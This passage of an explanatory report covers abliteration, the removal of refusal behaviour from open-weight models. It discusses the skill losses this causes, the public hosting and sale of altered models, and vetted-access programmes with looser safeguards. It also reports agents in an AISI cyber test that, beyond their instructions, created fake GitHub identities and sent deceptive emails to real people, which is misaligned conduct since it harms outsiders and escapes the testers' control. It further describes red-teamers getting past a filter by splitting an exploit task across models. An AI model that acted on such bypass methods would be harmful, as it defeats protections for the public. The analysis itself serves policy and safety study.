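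Commercial models do much better on other military work. Faculty panels at the US Army War College gave four of them, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the college's oral examination in strategic thinking. No examiner failed any of them. A model can therefore be useful to senior officers even if it refuses most of the veterans' questions.

### What each further answer cost

*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) introduced the model that the researchers altered, a military assistant that can run on a device with no internet connection. EdgeRunner made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on military material. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but this fine-tuning apparently did not, since the original and the military version both answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions.

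FitzGerald and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from the weights, using a variant of the projection from the 2024 experiment. They scored each version on ten military tests, covering subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and aircraft maintenance, and on seven general ones. They report each change as a share of the original score, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. These are nine points on the resulting curve:

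| Veterans' questions answered | KL divergence | Average change, military tests | Average change, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | 0 | – | – |
| 29.6% | 0.21 | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 50.2% | 0.32 | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | 0.43 | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | 0.60 | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 89.6% | 0.92 | −8.5% | −4.1% |
| 93.1% | 1.22 | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 90.7% | 1.76 | −22.9% | −6.8% |
| 82.7% | 2.62 | −34.2% | −10.3% |

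The first 66.5-point increase in the answer rate lowered military skill by 2.0%, or about 0.03% per point. The next 20.1 points lowered it by about 0.3% each, and the last 3.5 points before the peak by about 1.7% each. After the answer rate peaked at 93.1%, stronger ablation reduced it. The researchers don't explain this decline. The model may have been producing more muddled text that the scoring didn't count as an answer.

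How far a team should go along this curve depends on how many of its questions are sensitive. Suppose that a share *q* of them resembles the veterans' questions, and that the original model answers all the rest. If a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, and the loss of skill is the same on both kinds of question, a version that answers a share *a* of the sensitive questions and has lost a share *L* of its skill gives

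correct answers, relative to a model that never refuses = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *q* + *qa*).

Suppose a share *q* of a team's questions are of the kind the original model usually refuses. The original then scores 1 − 0.97*q*, and the version that answers 69.5% of such questions scores 0.98 × (1 − 0.305*q*), which is higher once *q* is above about 3%. The version that answers 93.1% scores 0.857 × (1 − 0.069*q*), which is higher than the 69.5% version's score only if *q* is above about 51%. A team whose questions are mostly routine would therefore lose more from the stronger ablation than it gained. A wrong answer about treating a wound can also do more harm than a refusal, which would raise both thresholds.

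The losses varied widely between subjects. In the version that answered 93.1%, the cybersecurity score fell by 4.0%, the smallest loss on any military test. The score for aircraft maintenance fell by 24.0% and the one for human resources by 28.0%, although neither subject has much to do with harm. The human resources test has only 76 questions, so its figure is imprecise. The cybersecurity test includes incident response, threat intelligence and security procedures. Its small loss is encouraging for security teams, although the test consists of 142 questions and answers and does not include practical work.

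Of the general test scores, school mathematics didn't change significantly at any ablation strength, but TruthfulQA had already fallen by 13.0% in the version that answered 69.5%. Arditi and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall in all 13 of their models. FitzGerald and colleagues read answers that strong ablation had turned from right to wrong and found that the reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so a user could not have spotted the damage from the form of the answers.

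### Answers that should have been refusals

The study's figures contain some evidence of spillover, though it doesn't report this as a result. The researchers list how often each version refused the general, non-military requests they used to guide the ablation. The most lightly altered version refused 95% of them. The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57% of the general requests, and the one that answered 93.1% refused only 10%. The ablation therefore also removed refusals on non-military subjects, which a military user might want to keep.

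Another of the study's benchmarks shows why a high answer rate isn't always good. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the benchmark's 1,047 questions, and the researchers found that many contain invented terms or can't be answered. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the carrier. Meta's Llama 4 Scout replied that it lacked the information for 12.1% of the set. The altered EdgeRunner model that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions never gave that reply and answered 76.0% of the set, so it must have made up some of its answers. The unaltered EdgeRunner model refused nearly all of the questions on safety grounds and hardly ever reported a lack of information either, so the ablation may not be the cause.

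### Why a small KL divergence can mislead

People who publish altered models often cite a low KL divergence as evidence that the model's skills are intact. Within EdgeRunner's curve, skill does fall fairly steadily as KL rises. Comparisons between different models are much less reliable. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 12B whose refusals someone else had reduced:

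| Altered model | KL divergence | Veterans' questions answered | Average change, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B, light ablation | 0.10 | 3.0% | −0.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, stronger ablation | 0.60 | 79.6% | −3.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | 95.5% | −12.3% |

Gemma's KL was a sixth of the stronger EdgeRunner version's, yet it lost four times as much skill. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell by 27.8%, and its school mathematics score fell by 18.2%. (The seven individual changes listed for Gemma average 13.4%, so the researchers may have calculated the 12.3% in a different way.)

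One reason for the mismatch is that KL is averaged over tokens. For small changes, the chance that a model picks a different token grows with the square root of the KL at that token. Two altered models could each write a 25-token reply with an average KL of 0.01, one with a KL of 0.01 at every token and the other with 0.25 at a single token and zero elsewhere. The square roots add up to 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first model should make about five times as many choices that differ from the original model's. The second model might still do worse if its one changed token is a digit in a calculation.

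Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this relationship on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. For each combination of model and text, the share of tokens on which the copy's top choice differed from the original's was close to

κ × √KL,

but κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. A KL of 0.04 could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of the choices had changed. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, KL pointed to the wrong one as the more changed in 11% of cases. Total variation, which adds up the differences in probability without taking logarithms, did so in 1%. None of the copies had been abliterated, but the problem comes from how KL is averaged, so it should affect abliterated models as well.

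A second reason is that people often measure KL only at the first token of each reply. A model can begin an answer exactly as before and make a mistake three sentences later. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared 56 altered models with their originals and found no correlation between first-token KL and the change in skill (−0.03). A measure taken over the original model's full answers did somewhat better (−0.48). The two models that lost the most skill were both within Young's limit of 0.1 for first-token KL. One of them, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, lost 53 percentage points on a coding test, which would make it useless for much security work.

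Even a perfect measure of the distance between an altered model and the original would not measure skill. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this distinction for compressed models. If ten of a model's correct answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct, the model has changed on 20 questions but its accuracy is the same. Teams therefore still have to test an altered model on their own tasks.

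### Training a military model without the refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues call ablation a stopgap. They argue that answer rates in the high 90s require losses of 10% to 30% in military skill, which they consider unacceptable. No version reached those rates on the veterans' questions; they occurred only on the model-written sets. For the long term, FitzGerald and colleagues propose giving military models their own complete post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), without the safety data that causes these refusals.

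The tradeoff curve gives this proposal some support. If refusal training becomes entangled with other skills, it makes sense not to add it in the first place. But the researchers didn't train such a model, so they couldn't measure what it would answer or how well it would perform. It might also still refuse some requests, since base models may already contain refusal circuits.

The starting model for the curve also refused unusually often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, while DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them without any alteration. That is only 2.8 points below the altered EdgeRunner model, a gap of about six questions that could easily be chance. DeepSeek R1 is far too large for the portable devices that EdgeRunner has in mind, but the company's smaller EdgeRunner Medium, a fine-tuned version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7%,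 and the study reports no ablation of it. Choosing a different starting model may therefore achieve most of what ablation did for the 20-billion-parameter one. The study's curve doesn't cover EdgeRunner Medium, so its task scores can't be compared with those of the ablated model.

Removing a model's remaining refusals can still reduce its general skill, even if it refused less to begin with. The unaltered Gemma 3 12B answered 41.8% of the veterans' questions, and its altered version lost more general skill than any of the EdgeRunner versions. However, someone else had made that altered version, and a more careful edit might have done less damage. A fairer test of the proposal would start from one base model and compare ordinary post-training, the same training followed by ablation, and post-training that leaves out only the safety data in question.

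Leaving out only that data would also fit the researchers' own view of safety. They write in their impact statement that many safety behaviours can and should remain, and that developers should exclude only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. The behaviours they discuss include limits on harassment, sexual material, deception, exposing personal information and unlawful impersonation. They also want altered models kept under strong security and away from vulnerable people such as children. But none of their tests measures whether the behaviours they want to keep survived the ablation, and the fall in general refusals from 95% to 10% suggests that many did not.

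The company has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because it sells the specialised models that the study recommends. Saltsman co-wrote the study. In its press release *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, EdgeRunner AI cited the research while announcing a sale and argued that the military needs AI "built from the ground up". By November 2026, the computer maker HP had agreed to sell PCs with EdgeRunner's software preinstalled, according to Blaze News' *This futuristic tech company is militarizing the PC* (2026).

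Outsiders can't easily check the military results because the company wrote the tests and keeps them private, citing national security. US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. The general tests are public and also show losses that grow with stronger ablation, which makes the overall pattern credible. But the 2% and 14.3% figures for military skill depend on the private tests.

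EdgeRunner AI has continued to adapt existing models. Its *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* announces a later model for the Army, which the company says it fine-tuned on Army data. The company claims up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks but gives no refusal rate.

### Objections to models that do not refuse

Pressure for such models also comes from the Pentagon. *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a January 2026 policy directed the Defense Department to use models free of company rules that might limit lawful military use. The policy also described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Some people at Anthropic feared that the military would trust models before they were ready for the battlefield, and that the mistakes could be deadly.

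That policy concerns the rules companies attach to their products, not a model's trained refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document, obtained by the outlet, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer had at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. She also objected to private companies deciding which guardrails should constrain a state's use of force.

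Khlaaf's second point challenges both sides of the debate. If companies shouldn't decide what a military model will do, then a developer's choice to train a model to refuse is as questionable as a choice to remove those refusals. The Pentagon makes a similar argument when it says the military should decide how to use what it buys. The disagreement is then about whether other checks on the military are strong enough.

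*The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (Batt, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that officers approve targets suggested by AI within seconds, so human review is mostly a formality. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, and that opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Neither piece discusses refusal rates. But if human review is as cursory as Batt claims, removing a model's refusals would remove one of the few remaining checks that might stop an unlawful request.

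Ordinary refusal training is a poor safeguard for this purpose. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that a prompt may not mention, such as who is near the target. A model that reacts to alarming words can refuse a medic's question about a chemical weapon and then help rank a list of targets identified only by number. *EdgeRunner 20B* states a more suitable standard, which is that the company's models must follow the laws of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

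The refusal benchmark can't show whether a model meets that standard. The researchers consider all 221 questions legitimate, so a model that answered everything, including a request to plan an attack on civilians, would get a perfect score. A buyer would also need a set of questions that the model should decline, written by people who know military law.

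## Public hosting and sale of modified models

Researchers at EdgeRunner AI wrote that altered military models need strong security. Thousands of other altered models are on public websites, and at least one company sells online access to them. A security team may accept some spillover when three trusted analysts use a model, but that reasoning doesn't apply when anyone can use it.

### How an altered model spreads

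Someone who wants fewer refusals downloads an open-weight model, edits its weights and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face. They may only want other researchers to check their work, or to save other security teams from repeating it. Others can then make quantised copies that run on cheaper computers, and companies with suitable hardware can offer the model to customers through a browser or an API. Those customers need neither the skill to alter a model nor the hardware to run it, and they can do the same things with it whatever the reason for the original edit.

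Removing a model's safeguards has also become much easier. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, describes how reporters used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's developer said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Altered copies can therefore exist before a host or a government has had time to assess the original.

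Editing a model quickly can damage its other abilities. Young found that one altered Gemma 4 model had lost much of its coding skill, and people who download an altered model often have no comparison that would reveal such a loss.

### What the counts include

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for July in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer on November 11. The developer of the removal tool also gave the Financial Times a count.

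| Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | about 600 |
| May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
| May 2026 | Models made with one removal tool, according to its developer | over 3,500 |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face models with tags for abliteration, "uncensored" or the same tool | over 6,500 |

The first two figures suggest a tenfold increase in about two years. The July figure isn't directly comparable with them because it covers more tags. Some of the 500 extra models may already have been on the site in May under a tag that NPR didn't count.

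These figures count published files, not distinct models. If a publisher uploads one edited model at five levels of precision, a search can return five entries. Tags can also be wrong or missing. Some of the "abliterated" models that Keluskar and colleagues tested appear to have been separate fine-tunes, and the count can miss an altered model if its publisher leaves out the tag.

None of the figures measures how much people use these models. The tool's developer, who has an interest in its popularity, told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model on average. That figure can't be converted into a number of users, because one person may download a file repeatedly or never run it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. People can also share copies without using the site.

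The counts are better evidence of how easy the models are to make and find. According to WXXI News, a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber models with safeguards removed by other methods. Abliteration needs no training data, so one would expect this if many of the publishers had little expertise.

### What Hugging Face removes

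Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reports that many others remain. He questions how Hugging Face is following its own content policy on uncensored models, which he thinks matters more now that the chip company Nvidia has bought the platform. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

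A host can easily apply a rule based on how publishers advertise their models, since the description is on the model's page. But a publisher can evade the rule by rewriting the description and uploading the same weights again. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but the host would have to test thousands of files. It would also cover tools that defenders use, because finding a flaw and exploiting it require many of the same skills.

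The host could instead remove every model that has been modified to refuse less, but this would make research harder. Fafuła and other researchers measured the side effects of abliteration by comparing public altered models with their originals. Without public copies, they would have had to make their own or ask for access, and buyers would know less about what the edits do. Removing a model also wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

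### A company that sells access

At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Z.ai also developed GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face investigate its breach. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Abliteration removed refusals by orthogonalization, another name for the weight edit from the 2024 experiment. The company markets the model for offensive security work, red-teaming (testing defences by simulating attacks) and testing AI agents.

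The company claims on its website that the original model's reasoning, coding and agent skills carry over unchanged. Results from other altered models cast doubt on this. EdgeRunner's model lost skill as its refusals fell, and David and Gervais found that an altered Llama model failed to operate its tools far more often than the original. GLM-5.3 may have kept more of its skill after the edit, but a customer would need test results for both versions to know.

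The company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do, according to SC Media's summary of the launch, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. This argument has some force, because a team can't test its defences against behaviour that its model refuses to reproduce. But it supports giving such a model to defenders, and the service is open to other people too. SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity verification.

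A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models won't write about self-harm or describe child sexual abuse material, and the company says it is working on preventing violence. It also offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions. This helps a business that wants to protect its users, but doesn't protect against a customer who means harm and leaves the restrictions off.

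Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that TechCrunch found the service complied with requests for help with stealing passwords and with growing a dangerous pathogen. The pathogen result is harder to defend and is a clear case of spillover from a product sold for security work, because people who test computer networks don't need such help. The company already blocks some subjects, so it could presumably block biological weapons too without making the service less useful to its intended customers.

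A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts, which someone who publishes a file can't do. But in October the company launched a cheaper model and advertised "zero input/output retention" for it, meaning that the company doesn't store what customers send or receive. Defenders have good reasons to want this, as Hugging Face did when it kept stolen credentials on its own machines. But if a customer turns out to be a criminal, the company will have no record of what the model told them.

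The company released the cheaper model in the same week that researchers disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. Wright calls this the worst possible time, while the company presented the model as a way to give defenders strong cyber capabilities for less money. Both have a point, because defenders and attackers are most rushed in the days after a flaw is disclosed and before it is fixed. Wright gives no example of anyone using the company's models to attack a website.

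Security firms disagree about whether they need such a service. Some told TechCrunch that uncensored models are valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The results in *Ablating Safety* favour fine-tuning, at least for small models. But a firm needs good examples and some expertise to fine-tune a model, while it can start using a commercial service the same day. For a small firm with an urgent job, that convenience may matter more than the difference in quality.

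Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, told his followers to expect a grey market of companies selling unrestricted versions of other developers' models. So far, Amahadeen's prediction has more support, because at least one such company exists and evidence of harm is much harder to find.

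### Compliance in tests and harm in the world

A counter-terrorism organisation tested how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism, in a pilot study published in July 2026. It collected nearly 2,500 responses, each to a single prompt that made no attempt to trick the model. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned about the danger but answered anyway. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help, judged against what a competent person could find through ordinary web searches.

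Two of the 27 models in the study were altered versions that members of the public had made and shared. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two produced about 185 of the 2,500 responses. About a third of all responses, or 830, were helpful, so at least 645 of the helpful ones, more than three quarters, came from models that nobody had deliberately stripped of their safety training.

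The original safety training was therefore a weak barrier in many of these models, so removing it makes less difference than it would in a model that refused reliably. Compliance is also an incomplete measure of danger, because a model that answers every request may answer some of them wrongly. Altered models can give false answers confidently, as Frank saw when Qwen3-8B stopped refusing political questions.

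In the counter-terrorism study, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests stated a research purpose instead of an openly harmful one. In the student competition, prompts that claimed authorisation drew more refusals than prompts that made no such claim. The same model could show both patterns, because only the counter-terrorism study compared a benign claim with an admission of bad intent.

Other tests found that altered models comply. The Irish Times reports that the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, got answers from altered models on biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. In September, Anthropic used abliteration and other techniques on GLM-5.3, and the altered model failed every refusal test. According to Wright, Anthropic concluded that state and non-state actors would probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm. This forecast comes from a company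 whose closed models compete with open ones. The test is also weak evidence about the startup's October model. Wright writes that GLM-5.3 powers it, but the startup's own announcement names a DeepSeek model.

The organisation behind the July study keeps a list of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The published total doesn't separate altered models from ordinary ones, and a link to a death doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without AI. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place, so some of the listed cases probably involve unaltered models.

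The public evidence specifically about altered models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes a person in an extremist chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. These accounts show interest among people who might do harm, but they don't establish that an attack took place or that the model gave correct information.

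The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring. People can run a downloaded model without an internet connection, so neither its developer nor its host can see what they ask. Investigators may find out only if they seize the computer, and prosecutions often come months or years after the events.

Researchers also disagree about how much terrorists would gain. Sceptics argue that terrorists favour cheap, simple and adaptable technology, that AI makes them more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. The July study largely accepts this account of terrorists' preferences but argues that an altered model on a private computer fits them well, since it costs little and no provider can cut off access. It may fit, but plenty of other cheap and simple technologies also meet those criteria, and terrorists do not adopt them.

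Tests of factual help may miss another danger. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska research centre, told NPR that he worries more about models that encourage a lonely person to go through with an attack. An answer could do this without giving any information beyond what a search engine provides.

### Duties for hosts and providers

The July study recommends that companies between a published model and its users share responsibility for misuse, including model repositories, hosting platforms and inference providers, which run models on their own hardware for customers. It proposes that inference providers make proportionate checks on customers who run altered models at scale. It also recommends that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before release, publish the results, and consider a restricted release or none if a highly capable model fails this test.

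The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, discusses narrower measures. According to WXXI News, it says platforms can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes" and recommends that developers evaluate their models' potential for harm before release.

Checks on inference providers would probably do the most to control the largest models. Few individuals can afford the hardware for a model with a trillion parameters, so most people who want to use an altered one need a provider. A small model can run on a laptop, so its users don't need a provider. Of these companies, only the repository host could intervene in that case, and it has little power over files that people have already copied.

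Checking customers also has a cost for defenders. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 intend to commit crimes. Its check rejects 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else:

- Criminals rejected: 100 × 0.90 = 90.
- Legitimate applicants rejected: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495.

The provider would turn away more than five legitimate customers for each criminal, and ten criminals would still get in. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage each criminal could do and on whether the rejected customers have alternatives. Independent researchers and small firms would probably suffer most, because they have fewer credentials to show. A provider could turn away fewer legitimate customers by letting rejected applicants appeal, or by asking for proof only when a customer wants the most dangerous capabilities.

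The developer of the removal tool objects to restrictions on principle. He told NPR that AI models are tools, that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". He is also working to keep his tool available if platforms take altered models down. His argument about power is a reason to be wary of letting a few companies choose who gets access, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that applies to everyone, such as requiring providers to know who their customers are.

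Some of the opposition is to measures much broader than identity checks on services that sell altered models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies opposed a ban on open weights. A ban would have denied Hugging Face's investigators GLM-5.2, the model they turned to during the breach. Identity checks would not have affected them, because they ran the model themselves.

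In the autumn of 2026, US federal law barely addressed the hosting and sale of modified models. Hacking and terrorism are crimes regardless of the tools used, but Gizmodo reported in September that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". In late April, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, and Representative Andy Ogles said it was frightening how readily available they were.

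In August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme under which the biggest developers give the government new models to check before release. The scheme exempts open-source models. Ending the exemption would not by itself bring altered models under review, because outsiders usually alter them after release. The government would also have to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, or place duties on the companies that host and sell altered versions.

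## Developer models with fewer safeguards for vetted users

Companies such as Abliteration offer models that rarely refuse requests, and customers don't have to firmly prove who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic offer security teams a more controlled alternative. Each company keeps its model's weights, vets applicants, and loosens the safeguards for those it approves. It can then monitor their use and revoke their access.

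Some of these offers change the model's training, while others change only the runtime filters around it. This difference greatly affects how often the model still refuses a defender's requests.

### OpenAI's two levels of access

In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. In August, Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from leading models.

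That month, OpenAI introduced two levels of access, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users an ordinary model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the runtime filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further to be better at specialised security work and to refuse less.

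OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced techniques, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login check.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised Sol's completion rate by half a percentage point, and the further training added another 93 points. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test therefore came from the model itself. OpenAI built the test around high-risk requests, though, and Blue access may help much more with everyday defence. The company says its filters can block legitimate work such as incident response, but it gives no completion rate for such work.

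GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym and at finding previously unknown flaws. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also beat it on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, although the gap narrowed when both models could take more steps. A team whose requests Sol already accepts may therefore get worse results on some tasks by switching, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

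### A stricter release for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company trained Astra to refuse more reliably. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%.

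GPT-6 Astra's safeguards also affect defenders. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release won't write proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI said before the launch that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

Astra's trained refusals can also vary by account. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the model so that it can be made more cautious, and that it uses this for accounts it flags as high risk. For those users, the model refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. A developer can therefore change how strict a model's own refusals are without maintaining a second set of weights.

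Only a small group of testers got full access at first, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow. The group included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way.

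Fable's cybersecurity filter first uses a probe on the model's activations to flag conversations that seem related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then helps decide which of those to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic says the filter triggered consistently on its tests of offensive skill, so the public gets almost no more help with such tasks from Fable than from Opus 4.8.

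This arrangement works only if the public can't get Mythos's skills out of Fable. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. But in four sessions, they got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the steps Fable wouldn't do. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced similar results on their own.

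Mythos still has its safety training. When Anthropic tested the shared model without filters or a system prompt, 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless. The system card says in one place that Mythos "has no safeguards", but this evidently refers to the filters, since Anthropic describes a separate "helpful-only" version for testing.

| Offer | Model's training | Runtime filters |
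|---|---|---|
| Sol with Daybreak Blue | Same as the public model | Cybersecurity filters removed |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Further training for security skill and fewer refusals | Reduced safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | Same as Fable 5.1 | Relaxed in certain fields |

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will respond when a security team asks for the same work in its own words. Sol writes exploits in benchmarks, but with its filters off it still refuses 98% of OpenAI's high-risk requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned Firefox crashes into full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts with its filters off. This suggests that Mythos's own refusals are less of an obstacle than Sol's, but it doesn't rule out that Mythos behaves like Sol, in which case relaxing the filters would leave most refusals of high-risk requests in place.

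When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, its verification programme for cybersecurity did not yet include the model. The company recommended that vetted defenders use Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, in the meantime. It also let all Enterprise customers use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Those customers get some of the model's skill without joining a verification programme, but only for that kind of work.

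### Getting access and losing it

Organisations apply to the programme through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, where they identify themselves and describe their professional use. Applicants then show government-issued identification. Individuals can also apply, and since September they have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device that stops someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

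The version of the programme's contract that OpenAI was using in August allows only authorised security work by the customer's own staff. The customer may not share or resell access without permission. OpenAI can, at its sole discretion, demand more documents, add restrictions, or end access without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must pay, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

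The contract adds stricter terms for government users. These users must be doing defensive work for an approved government mission or for government-validated infrastructure. They may not use the models for offensive operations, and contractors may use them only to support the approved work. The terms restrict use and don't describe a separately trained government model. They would not satisfy a military that wants a model to refuse as little as possible.

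Mistakes in vetting could do more harm as models improve. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test in which models attacked a hardened simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run with their safeguards off, while Sol failed every time. The median successful run with the newer model cost $168, so a criminal who passed a developer's checks could afford many attempts. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't mean they could break into any well-defended company.

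### Attacks that nobody requested

Checking customers protects against people who want to cause harm. It doesn't protect an honest customer whose model goes beyond its instructions.

This happened to AISI itself in July, during a test in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI says AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure their full ability, and had given them internet access to download tools. The agents also acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had never told them to deceive anyone, and said the deception "emerged as a by-product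 of pursuing the task", as quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

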